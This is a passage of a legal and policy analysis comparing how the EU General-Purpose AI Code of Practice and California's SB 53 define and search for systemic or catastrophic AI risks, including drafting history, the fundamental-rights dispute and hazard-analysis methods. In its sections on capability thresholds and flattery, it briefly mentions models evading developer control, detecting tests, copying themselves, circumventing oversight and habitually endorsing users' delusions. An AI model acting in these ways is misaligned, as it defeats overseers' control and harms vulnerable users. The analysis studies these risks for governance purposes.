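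The CBRN definition covers accidents as well as attacks, so a signatory has to consider risks such as a careless laboratory. Cyber offence would not normally cover a model that helps someone guess a neighbour's password, because the attack is neither large-scale nor sophisticated. Harmful manipulation probably excludes flattery. A model that habitually agrees with its users reaches a large population, but it is hard to call this a strategic distortion of their beliefs. If flattery is excluded, a signatory would have to treat it as a systemic risk only if the open-ended search identified it as one.

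### What happens to a risk after identification

Identified risks go through the same next stages whether they came from the search or from the list of four. Under Measure 2.2, the signatory writes scenarios in which the risk might materialise. In a cyber scenario, a criminal group might use the model to find flaws in hospital software. In a flattery scenario, someone with a developing delusion might talk to the model every night for months, receive constant agreement, and stop taking medication. The number of scenarios and their level of detail must be "appropriate", which the glossary defines in terms of what is suitable and necessary for assessing and mitigating systemic risk.

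Commitment 3 then requires the signatory to analyse the risk through five activities, which may overlap:

1. It gathers model-independent information about the risk.
2. It tests the model with methods that are at least state of the art.
3. It models the risk, which means building on the scenarios to set out the pathways by which harm could occur.
4. It estimates the probability and severity of harm. The estimate can be a word such as "moderate", a cell in a matrix, or a range of percentages and euros.
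5. It monitors the model after release, and gives an adequate number of independent evaluators free access for this purpose.

The tests must include "open-ended testing", which is different from open-ended identification. In open-ended testing, the signatory looks for unexpected behaviour or the limits of what the model can do, to better understand a risk it has already identified. This may well reveal something new, which could inform the next search. But a signatory cannot replace the search in Measure 2.1 with open-ended tests of, say, cyber offence.

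Identifying another risk therefore adds considerable work. Appendix 3, reproduced in vice-chair Alexander Zacherl's unofficial online edition, *Code of Practice* (2025), gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate testing time for most risks and methods. The signatory must also have independent outside evaluators test the model for the risk before release, unless it cannot find qualified ones or the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already met the Code's conditions.

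The two routes differ in how the signatory decides whether a risk is acceptable. Measure 4.1 normally calls for "systemic risk tiers", levels defined by what the model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. For cyber offence, a lower tier might describe a model that can find known kinds of flaw in small programs, and a higher tier might describe one that can break into a well-defended network unaided. If tests place the model in the lower tier, the signatory can explain which safeguards make that level acceptable.

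Tiers are compulsory for the four specified risks. For any other risk, the signatory may use "other appropriate" criteria if tiers are unsuitable. Such criteria suit harms that do not rise steadily with capability. For example, whether flattery hurts someone depends heavily on who is talking to the model and for how long, so a signatory might set a maximum share of test conversations in which the model endorses a delusion. This criterion is measurable, but Measure 4.1 explicitly requires only tiers to be measurable.

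The choice also affects what the signatory must put in its Framework. For each risk with tiers, the signatory must estimate, with reasons, when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far, and outline the safeguards each tier would require. A signatory that uses other criteria for flattery must make this forecast for cyber offence but not for flattery.

The other rules for acceptance are the same. The signatory must justify its criteria and include a safety margin for factors such as weak tests, later improvements in the model, and safeguards that people get around. It must judge the overall systemic risk as well as each risk separately. It may proceed with developing, releasing or using the model only if it finds the risks acceptable, so a risk that emerged from the search can stop a release just as one of the four named risks can. If the risks are not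 acceptable, the signatory must take whatever steps are necessary, which can include withholding or withdrawing the model. It must also add safeguards and repeat the process, starting with risk identification. CSET describes this process as repeating until every identified risk is acceptable.

### What the Model Report must contain about the search

Measure 7.3 requires the Model Report to describe the signatory's process for identifying risks of the types in Appendix 1.1. This requirement applies only to open-ended identification, since the four specified risks involve no identification process. The AI Office should therefore learn how the signatory searched even if the search found nothing.

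The Model Report must also describe the systemic risks the signatory identified and justify that description with estimates of each risk. It must compare the risks with and without safeguards, and explain the signatory's uncertainties and assumptions about how people will use the model and build it into other products. For each relevant test, the signatory must supply the results and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs.

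Measure 7.3 does not expressly mention the signatory's initial list of risks or its reasons for rejecting any of them. A signatory could describe its process in general terms without revealing that it had considered flattery and rejected it as not specific to high-impact capabilities. The AI Office could object, because the Model Report must contain "any information relevant to understanding" the results of identification, which arguably includes the reasons for rejecting a risk.

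Under Measure 10.1, signatories must also keep track of the processes and "key decisions" in their risk assessment, so that they can show the AI Office on request that they followed the Code. Deciding that a risk is not systemic is presumably a key decision. The records do not have to be in one place, and a signatory may wait for a request before compiling them.

If a signatory has to publish a summary of its Model Report, Measure 10.2 requires the summary to give a high-level description of the risk assessment results and the safeguards. It does not require the summary to describe how the signatory searched for risks.

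## Who chose the four compulsory risks, and why these?

Nine independent experts, the chairs and vice-chairs responsible for the safety chapter, chose the four specified systemic risks. Their initial list had six. Matthias Samwald chaired the working group on risk assessment, Yoshua Bengio the one on technical safeguards, and Marietje Schaake the one on governance. According to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the AI Office looked for expertise and independence, including an absence of financial interests, when it selected the chairs and vice-chairs.

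Companies, academics and civil society groups sent written comments. An initial consultation drew 427 submissions, and surveys on the first two drafts drew 354 and 336. The chairs also held workshops for AI developers. The chairs started work in October 2024, published a draft in November and gave participants until the 28th of that month to respond. They acknowledged in the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) that they had not had enough time to produce detailed proposals.

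### From six risks to four

| Text | Compulsory risks | Duty regarding other risks |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyber offence; CBRN; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; large-scale discrimination | Signatories "may identify" others |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Cyber offence; CBRN; loss of human oversight; large-scale harmful manipulation; large-scale illegal discrimination | Signatories must consider a further list, including privacy and major accidents, when they look for others |
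| Third draft, March 2025 | Cyber offence; CBRN; loss of control; harmful manipulation | Signatories must select others that they can reasonably foresee, if these are specific to high-impact capabilities; a list for "potential consideration" now includes discrimination |
| Final text, July 2025 | The same four | Signatories must search for others by a set process, drawing on examples that include discrimination |

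The duty to look for risks beyond the compulsory list became stronger as the list got shorter. The first draft had signatories promise to identify systemic risks "continuously and thoroughly", but let them decide whether to consider any besides the six. The final text requires them to look for others.

The first draft of the Code listed automated AI research as a separate risk because it could greatly speed up AI development, with unpredictable results. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (December 2024) made it an example under "loss of human oversight" instead, explaining that capabilities are not risks in themselves. The final definition of loss of control still mentions models that create or improve other AI systems autonomously, but the definition is about people losing control of a model. If a company's researchers stay in charge while AI greatly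 speeds up their work, the Code no longer requires the company to assess the speed alone.

Large-scale discrimination was still on the compulsory list in the second draft, which gave the example of many organisations using models to make high-stakes automated decisions about people. In March 2025, the third draft moved discrimination to the list for "potential consideration", alongside privacy, child sexual abuse material and the environment. It also required risk tiers only for the four remaining compulsory risks, so developers no longer had to define levels of discrimination risk.

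The definitions of the risks that stayed on the list changed too. In the first draft, manipulation included misinformation, loss of trust in the media and the "homogenisation or oversimplification of knowledge". Later definitions focus on distorting people's behaviour or beliefs. The CBRN entry covered only attacks until the third draft added accidents.

### The drafters' reasons

The drafters gave their fullest account of how they chose in December 2024, when they published the considerations they had used. Some came from the AI Act's definition of systemic risk, and others concerned the nature of the harm, such as how fast it happens and whether anyone can reverse it. The remaining three were practical:

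- Major international frameworks recognise the risk. The drafters cited the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct, an interim international scientific report on AI safety, and work by the United Nations and the OECD.
- Model developers can assess the risk, or someone can reasonably develop a method for doing so.
- Developers, scientists or others have already shown that they can assess some aspects of it.

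These criteria are sensible for rules that companies must follow straight away, but they favour dangers that people have already studied. A danger that nobody had noticed would fail at least the first and the third. Unusually, the drafters also published the list of risks before the criteria. In the first draft, they listed six risks and asked readers which criteria should determine whether a risk is systemic. They may have had working criteria from the start, as the second draft implies.

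The drafters removed the practical criteria in March 2025, saying they could change and might depend on a signatory's circumstances. The final text instead cites the Act's definition and "international approaches", and refers to recital 110, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act. Recital 110 mentions weapons, offensive cyber capabilities and problems of control, but also harmful bias, discrimination and threats to privacy. It therefore explains why the four risks were included much better than why discrimination was left out.

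The international reports leave the same gap. The 2025 International AI Safety Report describes biased outputs, privacy violations and non-consensual intimate images as well-established harms. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) points out that Bengio chaired both that report and one of the Code's working groups. The drafters can therefore hardly have overlooked the report.

They gave two reasons for shortening the list. They wanted it to focus on risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, the AI Act's wording. They also considered some of the removed risks serious but thought other rules dealt with them better, including the Act's own rules for finished AI systems, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act.

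### The dispute over fundamental rights

The third draft angered politicians who had negotiated the AI Act. In *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, Benifei, Artigas, Voss and colleagues (2025) complained to Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen that assessing various risks to fundamental rights and democracy was now "entirely voluntary". They said the negotiators had never intended this, and urged her to reject the Code if necessary. The signatories included the European Parliament's lead negotiator, the representative of the Spanish presidency and members of four political groups.

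The politicians' phrase "entirely voluntary" was an overstatement. Under the third draft, signatories "shall" select any other systemic risk that they can reasonably foresee, provided it is specific to high-impact capabilities. But they had to consult the list of other risks only "as appropriate", and the drafters described these as risks that developers "may choose to assess". In practice, companies would probably have treated assessing them as almost voluntary.

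Their legal argument was that the drafters had confused the question of whether a developer has extra duties with the question of which risks it must assess. A model's capabilities help to determine whether its developer has those duties. Once it does, they argued, it must assess every systemic risk, including risks to fundamental rights, with no further filter. But the word "specific" in the Act's definition of systemic risk is such a filter, and they did not show in the letter why that word should be disregarded. Hacker and colleagues would also prefer a more open rule, but they conclude that a risk counts as systemic only if it is significantly greater in the most advanced models.

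Even so, the drafters could have kept discrimination on the list, since Hacker and colleagues think it meets the test. They find mixed evidence on whether bias grows with model size, but argue that people use the most advanced models for more purposes and trust them more, so the same bias does more damage. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), from the European office of the Center for Democracy and Technology, cites research on African American English. That research found that larger models processed the dialect better but could also show more prejudice against it.

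CDT also examined the other laws on which the drafters relied, and found large gaps:

- Most of the AI Act's protections for fundamental rights apply to finished AI systems, and a product built on a very powerful model may fall outside the high-risk categories.
- The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.
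- The Digital Markets Act requires no assessment of fundamental rights.
- How the GDPR applies to AI models is still partly unsettled, and regulators decide case by case whether a model counts as anonymous.

A wider group of organisations, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, ARTICLE 19 and the 5Rights Foundation, also wrote to Virkkunen. Their letter, CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), responds to another argument for the change, that these risks arise more clearly in finished products than in models. The argument has some merit, because whether a model discriminates against job applicants depends partly on how an employer uses it. But manipulation also depends partly on how a model is used, and it stayed on the list. In its comments on the first draft, the AI company Hugging Face had called manipulation too context-dependent to evaluate meaningfully in the model alone.

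The civil society groups also raised an objection very close to the systems safety one, that the third draft had replaced "risk investigation and discovery" with an optional selection of risks by developers. They added that outside evaluators could not make up for this, because they would assess only the risks the developer had identified. The letter quotes an explainer in which the chairs said they wanted to make compliance "as easy as possible" with a safety framework that "many companies are already using". The groups replied that only one of the company frameworks cited there seriously addressed human rights and child sexual abuse content.

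### What companies wanted

Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models, wanted a different list. Its *EU AI Act* (2024) describes the six risks in the first draft as narrow and partly speculative. The company was more worried about businesses putting ordinary products into use too early, which could lead to, for example, AI-written code causing a global computer outage. It also argued that automated AI research at most contributes to other risks, which is roughly how the drafters treated it a week later.

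Hugging Face's explanation for the original choice was that several large developers had already published safety strategies on these topics, so the drafters could expect those developers to accept such a list more readily than one written by outsiders.

Industry also complained about the workload. Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden* reported that twelve digital associations called the third draft encouraging but insufficient and objected to its reporting obligations. Fortune (2025) reported that the leading American AI companies had stepped up their lobbying against parts of the Act. Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* described the treatment of human rights as a sign that the process was "buckling under pressure from corporate interests".

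That is plausible but hard to verify. The drafters attributed many changes to "stakeholder feedback" without naming the stakeholders, and they did not cite feedback as a reason for removing discrimination. Lobbying against the Act also doesn't show that any company asked for that change.

Benifei said that in the final text lawmakers had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and developers had "obtained important concessions", according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that took part in the drafting, was pleased that the labels "selected" and "other" had gone. Its *GPAI Code of Practice* says that the Code no longer treats risks to fundamental rights as secondary.

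The labels are gone, but discrimination is still not one of the risks that every signatory must assess. Hacker and colleagues call the list a compromise, since the four risks are largely traditional AI safety concerns, with only a limited reference to fundamental rights under manipulation. They acknowledge that discrimination could still be included through open-ended identification, but they doubt whether developers and the AI Office will use it that way.

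### Was there a hazard analysis behind the list?

The drafters took risks that people had already named, compared them with legal and practical criteria, and revised the result after each round of comments. They describe no hazard analysis in any of the four texts.

*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, which appeared during the drafting, recommended system safety as a "fruitful blueprint" for the Code. The civil society groups pointed to a hazard taxonomy by MLCommons, an engineering consortium, as proof that practical hazard identification is possible. But a taxonomy is a catalogue, so Khlaaf's criticism of catalogues applies to it.

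The process therefore answers only part of the systems safety objection. It largely satisfies the demand that developers not decide alone which harms count, because experts without financial interests made the choice and critics could read each draft. But it falls well short of a documented method that others could repeat. Another nine experts could apply the same criteria and keep discrimination on the list, as the drafters themselves did in December 2024.

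Developers also influenced the list indirectly. One practical criterion was whether anyone had already shown how to assess a risk, and developers had done some of that work on risks they had chosen themselves. ALLAI complains that the last stages of drafting included several closed-door workshops with developers, and that the Code largely formalises what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were already doing.

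The drafters' best defence is that they never meant the list to be complete. In March 2025 they wrote that they wanted to avoid locking in "an inappropriately small set of systemic risks" while so much was uncertain. A compulsory minimum can reasonably consist of well-known dangers if there is another reliable way to find the rest.

### How the list can change

The AI Office and the AI Board must review the Code regularly, and the AI Office may encourage and facilitate updates, for example when new systemic risks emerge. According to the preamble to the third draft, signatories would need to sign an update, so a fifth compulsory risk would presumably bind only the companies that signed it.

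In a statement published with the *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs asked the Commission for a firmer schedule of regular reviews, for instance every two years, which would put the first in mid-2027. They also proposed emergency updates that could take effect immediately in very rare cases. The third draft had described these as a response to an imminent threat of large-scale, irreversible harm, but left open how they would work. An update probably could not take effect immediately if every signatory had to sign it first.

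In a note in the second draft, the AI Office observed that systemic risk has to mean the same thing for all developers, whether or not they sign the Code, and suggested that the list might belong in the Office's own guidelines. It could then presumably have added a risk without collecting new signatures. But the four risks stayed in the Code, so until the next revision the AI Office can warn signatories of a new danger but cannot add it to the compulsory list.

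## Does SB 53 require a search beyond its own list?

SB 53 does not require a search beyond its own list. Large frontier developers must assess catastrophic risks, which the law defines with a closed list, and no provision requires them to look for other kinds of danger. Some of their duties do require searching, but only for ways their models could cause the listed catastrophes, even though the wording is loose enough to suggest something like the Code's open-ended identification.

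### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The definition, which AGORA reproduces with the rest of the statute, has several conditions, and a risk must meet all of them.

The risk has to be "foreseeable and material", but the statute defines neither word. In negligence law, a harm is usually foreseeable if a reasonable person would have foreseen it, whether or not the defendant did. If California's courts applied that test to SB 53, a developer could not excuse itself by saying it had never looked for the risk. That possibility gives developers a reason to search carefully, but only for risks that meet the other conditions.

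The way the developer develops, stores, uses or releases the model must "materially contribute" to the harm, but the model need not be the only cause. Leaving a model on a badly protected server could count if someone steals the model.

The harm must be death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. Deaths and serious injuries count together, so 20 deaths and 31 serious injuries would be enough. Property can be intangible, but a fall in the value of shares does not count.

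All this harm must come from a single incident, but the statute does not define "incident". Releasing a pathogen is surely one incident, even if people keep falling ill for months. It is less clear whether a model that steals from a thousand banks over a year, using the same method each time, has caused one incident or a thousand.

Finally, the incident must involve a frontier model doing at least one of the following:

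- giving expert-level help with making or releasing a CBRN weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, in either case with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evading the control of its developer or user.

This last condition makes the list closed. If the definition had specified only the size of the harm, developers would have had to consider every way their models might kill 51 people in one incident. STPA starts from a loss in much the same way. SB 53 also specifies the loss, but it covers only three ways of causing it.

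Evading control is the most open-ended of the three categories, because the statute does not limit what the model does afterwards. A model that evaded its operator's control and shut down a power grid would qualify. So would one that caused a kind of disaster nobody has yet imagined, as long as the disaster began with the model evading control.

The three routes are hard to read as mere examples. The definition of catastrophic risk uses "means" and requires the model to be doing "any of the following". Where the drafters wanted to give examples, they wrote "including", as in the requirement that developers report imminent dangers to an appropriate authority, "including any law enforcement agency".

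### What the definition leaves out

SB 53 also has three express exclusions. One covers information already publicly available in substantially similar form outside a foundation model, the statute's term for a general-purpose model. If a model repeats a passage from a chemistry textbook, the risk from that passage does not count. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a September hearing, suggests that this exclusion has limits. It contrasts a search engine, which can direct someone to facts about deadly pathogens, with a model that can combine those facts and guide the person through making a new pathogen. Such guidance is probably not available elsewhere in a similar form.

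Another exclusion covers lawful activity of the federal government, which presumably includes many military uses. The remaining exclusion covers harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. It adds little, since the definition already requires a material contribution.

The list excludes far more than these provisions do, including most accidents. Suppose the owner of the chemical plant with neighbouring tanks of bleach and acid uses an AI agent, built on a frontier model, to direct deliveries. The agent sends a load of acid to the bleach tank, and the gas kills 120 people in the nearby town. The deaths result from a single incident and are well above the threshold. But the agent did not help anyone make a weapon, and it did not evade anyone's control, because it was doing its assigned job, though badly. A human dispatcher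 who made the same mistake would not normally be guilty of murder or assault. SB 53 therefore does not require the model's developer to assess this risk, although hazard analysis is meant to find dangers of this kind.

### Could another provision open the list?

A large frontier developer's frontier AI framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten matters:

1. incorporating national and international standards and industry best practices;
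2. setting and assessing thresholds for dangerous capabilities;
3. applying safeguards based on those assessments;
4. reviewing the assessments and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house;
5. using outside assessors;
6. updating the framework;
7. protecting unreleased models from theft and tampering;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. making sure, through internal governance, that all this happens;
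10. assessing and managing catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models.

SB 53 defines a frontier AI framework as protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". This definition does not mention identifying risks, which the Code makes a separate commitment. Two of the ten items the framework must cover do mention identifying, but they refer to capabilities and incidents.

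The item on standards looks like the best candidate for a broader duty, but SB 53 only requires a developer to describe its approach to incorporating standards. According to the September analysis, the bill prescribes no particular standards for what companies disclose and "simply requires developers to explain whether and how" they deal with catastrophic risks. General risk management standards usually include a step for identifying risks, and one could argue that the Code's open-ended search is becoming an industry best practice now that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the Code. But a developer could adopt a standard that calls for a wide search, apply it only to the listed catastrophes, and comply.

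Setting thresholds requires more thought. The developer has to describe how it decides whether a model has "capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk", and the statute does not list those capabilities. For evading control, they might include detecting that the model is being tested or copying itself to another server. A conscientious developer would need many threat models to identify them, and might discover routes to catastrophe that nobody had written down before. But it would still be working backwards from the catastrophes listed in the statute, so it would not need a threshold for a model's ability to sway voters, however strong, unless that ability could contribute to one of them.

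The item on internal use extends the duty to models that the public cannot yet use. Its phrase "risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms" follows "catastrophic risk" and "including", so it covers only risks that meet the catastrophic threshold. The item adds situations that a developer must consider, but it does not add a new kind of danger.

The Department of Technology does not reconsider the list in its yearly review either, because the review does not cover the definition of catastrophic risk. Officials must assess recent evidence relevant to the law's purposes, so they could presumably mention a new danger in their report, but only the Legislature could add it to the list.

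New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, follows the same definition, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) points out. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) also repeats California's exclusions. However, New York's annual reports, which start in 2028, can recommend changes to any part of the law.

A lawyer arguing for a broader reading of California's list would probably cite two more general passages. In its findings, the Legislature expresses concern about catastrophic risks from "both malicious uses and malfunctions", and the misdirected acid is a malfunction in the ordinary sense. The act also calls for courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes. These passages might decide a borderline case, such as whether two linked attacks are a single incident, but they are unlikely to persuade a court to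 add a fourth route to the three in the definition.

SB 53's whistleblower protections also depend on the list. They cover employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk. An employee who warned that the model was prone to mixing up chemical deliveries would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, unless the warning also revealed a violation of SB 53.

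The statute can still make a broader search legally binding if a developer has promised one. A large developer must follow its published frontier AI framework, so if it promises there to look for new kinds of severe harm before every release, it arguably has to do so. The company might reply that a promise about other harms isn't part of the framework, because the statute defines that document in terms of catastrophic risks. It could also withdraw the promise, as long as it published the revised framework and a justification within 30 days.

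### How the list narrowed during 2025

SB 53 began as a bill to protect whistleblowers and plan a public computing cluster. AGORA's *California SB 53 March 2025 (CalCompute and Whistleblowers)* (2025) contains an early definition of what the bill then called "critical risk". At that stage, the definition only determined which warnings the law would protect. By July, the bill also required developers to publish a safety and security protocol, the forerunner of the frontier AI framework, and the definition had become the basis for risk assessment. The bill reached its final form in early September.

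The definition shrank most in its coverage of crimes. The March version covered conduct by a model, "with limited human intervention", that would violate any part of California's Penal Code requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53* (2025) notes that it also covered soliciting or aiding such a crime. A person whose gross negligence kills someone can be guilty of manslaughter, so this version might have included an especially reckless delivery of acid to the wrong tank. The July text replaced the general reference to the Penal Code with extortion, theft and "a serious or violent felony". The final version lists only murder, assault, extortion and theft, and it requires that the model act with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, instead of with "limited" human intervention.

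The bill's coverage of cyberattacks also narrowed. In March, it counted any cyberattack that did enough damage. The Assembly committee's July analysis, also called *SB 53* (2025), describes a separate definition of "dangerous capability" that included the capacity to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". The final text dropped assistance and counts cyberattacks, like the listed crimes, only when the model acts without meaningful human supervision.

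The March definition did not require the harm to come from a single incident. The July text referred to a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", which might have allowed a thousand similar bank robberies to be counted together. The enacted law refers only to a "single incident".

Other changes broadened the definition, even as it came to cover fewer kinds of disaster. The Assembly committee's July amendments lowered the threshold from more than 100 people to more than 50, so the definition included smaller disasters. The March text had covered only risks that a developer's activities "will result in" the harm. The later wording, "materially contribute", is easier to satisfy and includes less direct causes.

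SB 53 also came to require less detail about how developers assess risk. The July text would have required a developer to describe its testing procedures "in specific detail", including tests for risks from malfunctions, misuse and loss of control. It would also have required the developer to state how far outsiders could reproduce its assessments, which is very close to the systems safety demand for a method that others can repeat. Both requirements were later removed. Even with them, the July text did not require a search beyond its own list, because its definition of dangerous capability was also closed.

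The September analysis says that the author narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. The changes it mentions include the new exclusions, the merging of "dangerous capabilities" into the definition of catastrophic risk, and the removal of independent audits that would have begun in 2030. It does not explain why helping a human attacker no longer counts. Yet it observes that launching a large cyberattack once took a skilled computer scientist and that a frontier model can now write the malicious code, which is a good reason to worry about models helping unskilled attackers and to count that help.

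The legislators also knew about dangers that the list leaves out. Both Assembly analyses discuss persuasive chatbots that could "undermine democratic institutions" and flaws in a single widely used model that could disrupt health care or finance. None of the three versions treats manipulation as a catastrophic risk in its own right.

### Five cases under the two texts

The table assumes that the developer is both a large frontier developer under SB 53 and a signatory to the Code, and that each of the first three cases could cause enough harm to pass California's threshold.

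| Case | Does SB 53 require an assessment? | Does the Code require an assessment? |
|---|---|---|
| A model helps someone make a biological weapon | Yes, if the help is "expert-level assistance" and not already publicly accessible in similar form | Yes, under the specified CBRN risk |
| A model carries out a cyberattack on its own | Yes: a "cyberattack" with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" | Yes, under cyber offence, if the attack is "large-scale" and "sophisticated" |
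| A person directs the same attack throughout | No, because there is meaningful human oversight | Yes, under cyber offence, which covers "enabling" such attacks |
| Someone uses a model to manipulate an election | No: none of the listed kinds of conduct fits | Yes, under harmful manipulation: "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" |
| A model contributes to many separate deaths | No: the deaths do not arise from "a single incident" | Only if the open-ended search, which starts from risks such as those to public health, identifies a systemic risk |

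Oddly, the more closely a criminal supervises the model during an attack, the less SB 53 requires its developer to assess. An attacker who chooses the targets and approves each step clearly exercises meaningful oversight, even if the model does all the technical work and the attacker could never have done it alone. The statute also covers evading the developer's control, but it refers to a model doing the evading, and a model tricked into ignoring its safety rules would be obeying its user. Many real attacks will fall between full autonomy and constant direction, and the statute has no test for when oversight stops being meaningful.

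A developer may find it hard to test for one kind of attack without learning about the other, since a model that can break into a network unaided can probably also help a person do it. The gap matters more for safeguards, because a developer could comply with SB 53 by preventing its model from attacking anything unsupervised while doing little to stop people from using it to carry out attacks.

Election manipulation falls outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. It need not injure anyone or damage property. Even if the election result led to riots in which 60 people died, the manipulation would not qualify, because persuading voters is not one of the three kinds of model behavior the definition lists.

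The separate deaths are the hardest case for both texts. Suppose that over a year 60 people, each talking to the same flattering model, come to believe they no longer need their medication, and die. SB 53 would not apply, because there is no single incident and the model has done nothing on the list. The phrase "course of conduct" in the July version of the bill might have linked the deaths, but that version still required a dangerous capability, and flattery was not one. Under the Code, flattery probably falls outside the four specified risks, and a signatory could decide that it is not systemic. Whether anyone must assess this danger therefore depends on how well the signatory searches for other risks.

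## Does the Code's open-ended search amount to a hazard analysis?

The Code's open-ended search does not amount to a hazard analysis, although a signatory could use one to carry it out. Measure 2.1 specifies what a signatory must take into account and what it must decide at the end, but gives little guidance on how to get from one to the other. A developer could claim to have followed the measure after running a full STPA or after spending an afternoon on web searches.

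### The Code against the five tests

The Code does best on incidents (test 5). After a serious incident, a signatory must investigate the causes and effects "with a view to informing systemic risk assessment". Its report to the AI Office must include the chain of events, a root cause analysis and any related patterns, such as near misses. Even an incident involving a competitor's similar model can require the signatory to update its Model Report, which means repeating the search. These rules suit sudden harms better than gradual ones, because the incident report must give at least approximate start and end dates, which are hard to identify for a harm such as increasing loneliness.

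Incident databases, which the Code suggests as a source of information, have another weakness. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that many of them rely on voluntary reports, so they may reflect the events that attract the most attention rather than the most likely or most severe ones. Marta Ziosi was a vice-chair of the working group that drafted the Code's rules on risk assessment.

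The Code also does fairly well on recording risks and safeguards (test 4), at least for risks that the signatory accepts as systemic. The Model Report must describe every safety mitigation and its limitations, and each update must explain what changed and why. The Code requires much less documentation of risks that the signatory rejects. According to Ziosi and colleagues, other industries commonly keep a risk register that records the scope of the search, its assumptions and methods, and later changes. The Code requires signatories to supply some of this information but not to keep a register, and it requires no safeguards against dangers they have judged not to be systemic.

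Who decides which harms count (test 3) depends on the stage. At the start, the developer has little choice, because the search begins from interests that legislators chose to protect, such as public health and fundamental rights. These work much like the losses in STPA, since a risk to public health counts whatever causes it. The Code is stricter than STPA here, because a company using STPA may leave out a loss it would rather not study. But the developer then compiles the list of risks, analyses them and decides which are systemic. The signatories "recognise" the importance of engaging civil society, academics and lay people, but they do not commit to asking these groups which harms belong on the list.

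The Code calls for a fuller description of the system and its setting (test 1) than many developers have been producing. Ziosi and colleagues found that many companies' frameworks concentrate on what a model can do and are less systematic about where and how people use it. The Code's list of risk sources includes the level of human oversight, the number of users, and interactions with other AI systems. However, the subject of the assessment is still the model. A recital limits the chapter to models "and not AI systems", and says the assessment should cover the surrounding software only "as reasonably foreseeable".

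Gardhouse and colleagues argue that a developer cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only when someone combines its model with particular tools in a particular place. They describe an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a vending machine. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but the same system lost more than $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*, where it gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. So "reasonably foreseeable" seems a fair limit for products that other companies build, but it is harder to defend for a developer's own products. The Code requires developers to monitor the model within their own products after release, but not to describe those products before the search for risks begins.

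The search fails test 2, which requires a documented method that others could repeat. The Code calls Measure 2.1 a "structured process", but the structure is only a sequence of listing, analysing and deciding. It has nothing like STPA's four questions, which force analysts to go through every command in turn. The suggested ways of gathering information are optional, so web searches and a literature review can suffice, and these tend to find dangers that somebody has already written about.

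Engineering has several methods that the drafters could have used. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team goes through a process and applies guide words such as "no", "more" and "less" to find ways in which it could depart from its design. The structured what-if technique (SWIFT) uses prompts about matters such as timing and amount. The Code mentions neither method. For later stages, it requires signatories to use "at least state-of-the-art" methods to test models, to model risks and to estimate them, but that phrase does not appear in Measure 2.1. Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh (2026), in *Global AI Governance Overview*, reviewed more than 40 regulatory documents and found a similar pattern of detailed structural requirements with too little guidance on how to carry out a risk assessment.

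The drafters had some reason not to name a method. Ziosi and colleagues think established methods can work poorly for general-purpose models, because engineers developed them for bounded and predictable systems. Still, the Code could have required signatories to choose a systematic method and justify the choice.

### Harms that shrink as models improve

A signatory can find a danger and still drop it, because a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Of the three readings of this condition that Hacker and colleagues consider, the narrowest would require a kind of danger that only the most advanced models pose. That would exclude almost everything, since older models can also assist with cyberattacks or disinformation. The broadest would include any danger from capabilities that the most advanced models have, even if weaker models share them, so a danger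 that comes from the ability to write text would qualify.

They adopt an intermediate reading, under which the danger must be significantly greater in the most advanced models. The AI Act defines risk as a combination of probability and severity, both of which vary by degree. The Commission also assumes in its guidelines that "high-impact capabilities" means more than generic abilities such as producing text.

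This reading affects whether hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up, counts as a risk specific to advanced models. One study that Hacker and colleagues cite measured hallucination rates of 40% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for GPT-4, both now long out of date. Other research also finds that the rate falls as models get larger and newer. If the signatory looks only at how often a model is wrong, hallucination is a smaller risk in advanced models and therefore not specific to them.

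But advanced models may also be more convincing when they are wrong, for instance because they back false claims with sources that look genuine. Suppose users act on one in ten of GPT-3.5's false answers and on one in four of GPT-4's. Out of 100 answers, GPT-3.5 would mislead users 4 times and GPT-4 about 7 times, despite its lower error rate. These proportions are invented, and a signatory would have to measure the real ones. Hacker and colleagues call this argument at best a "narrow road" to recognising hallucination as a systemic risk.

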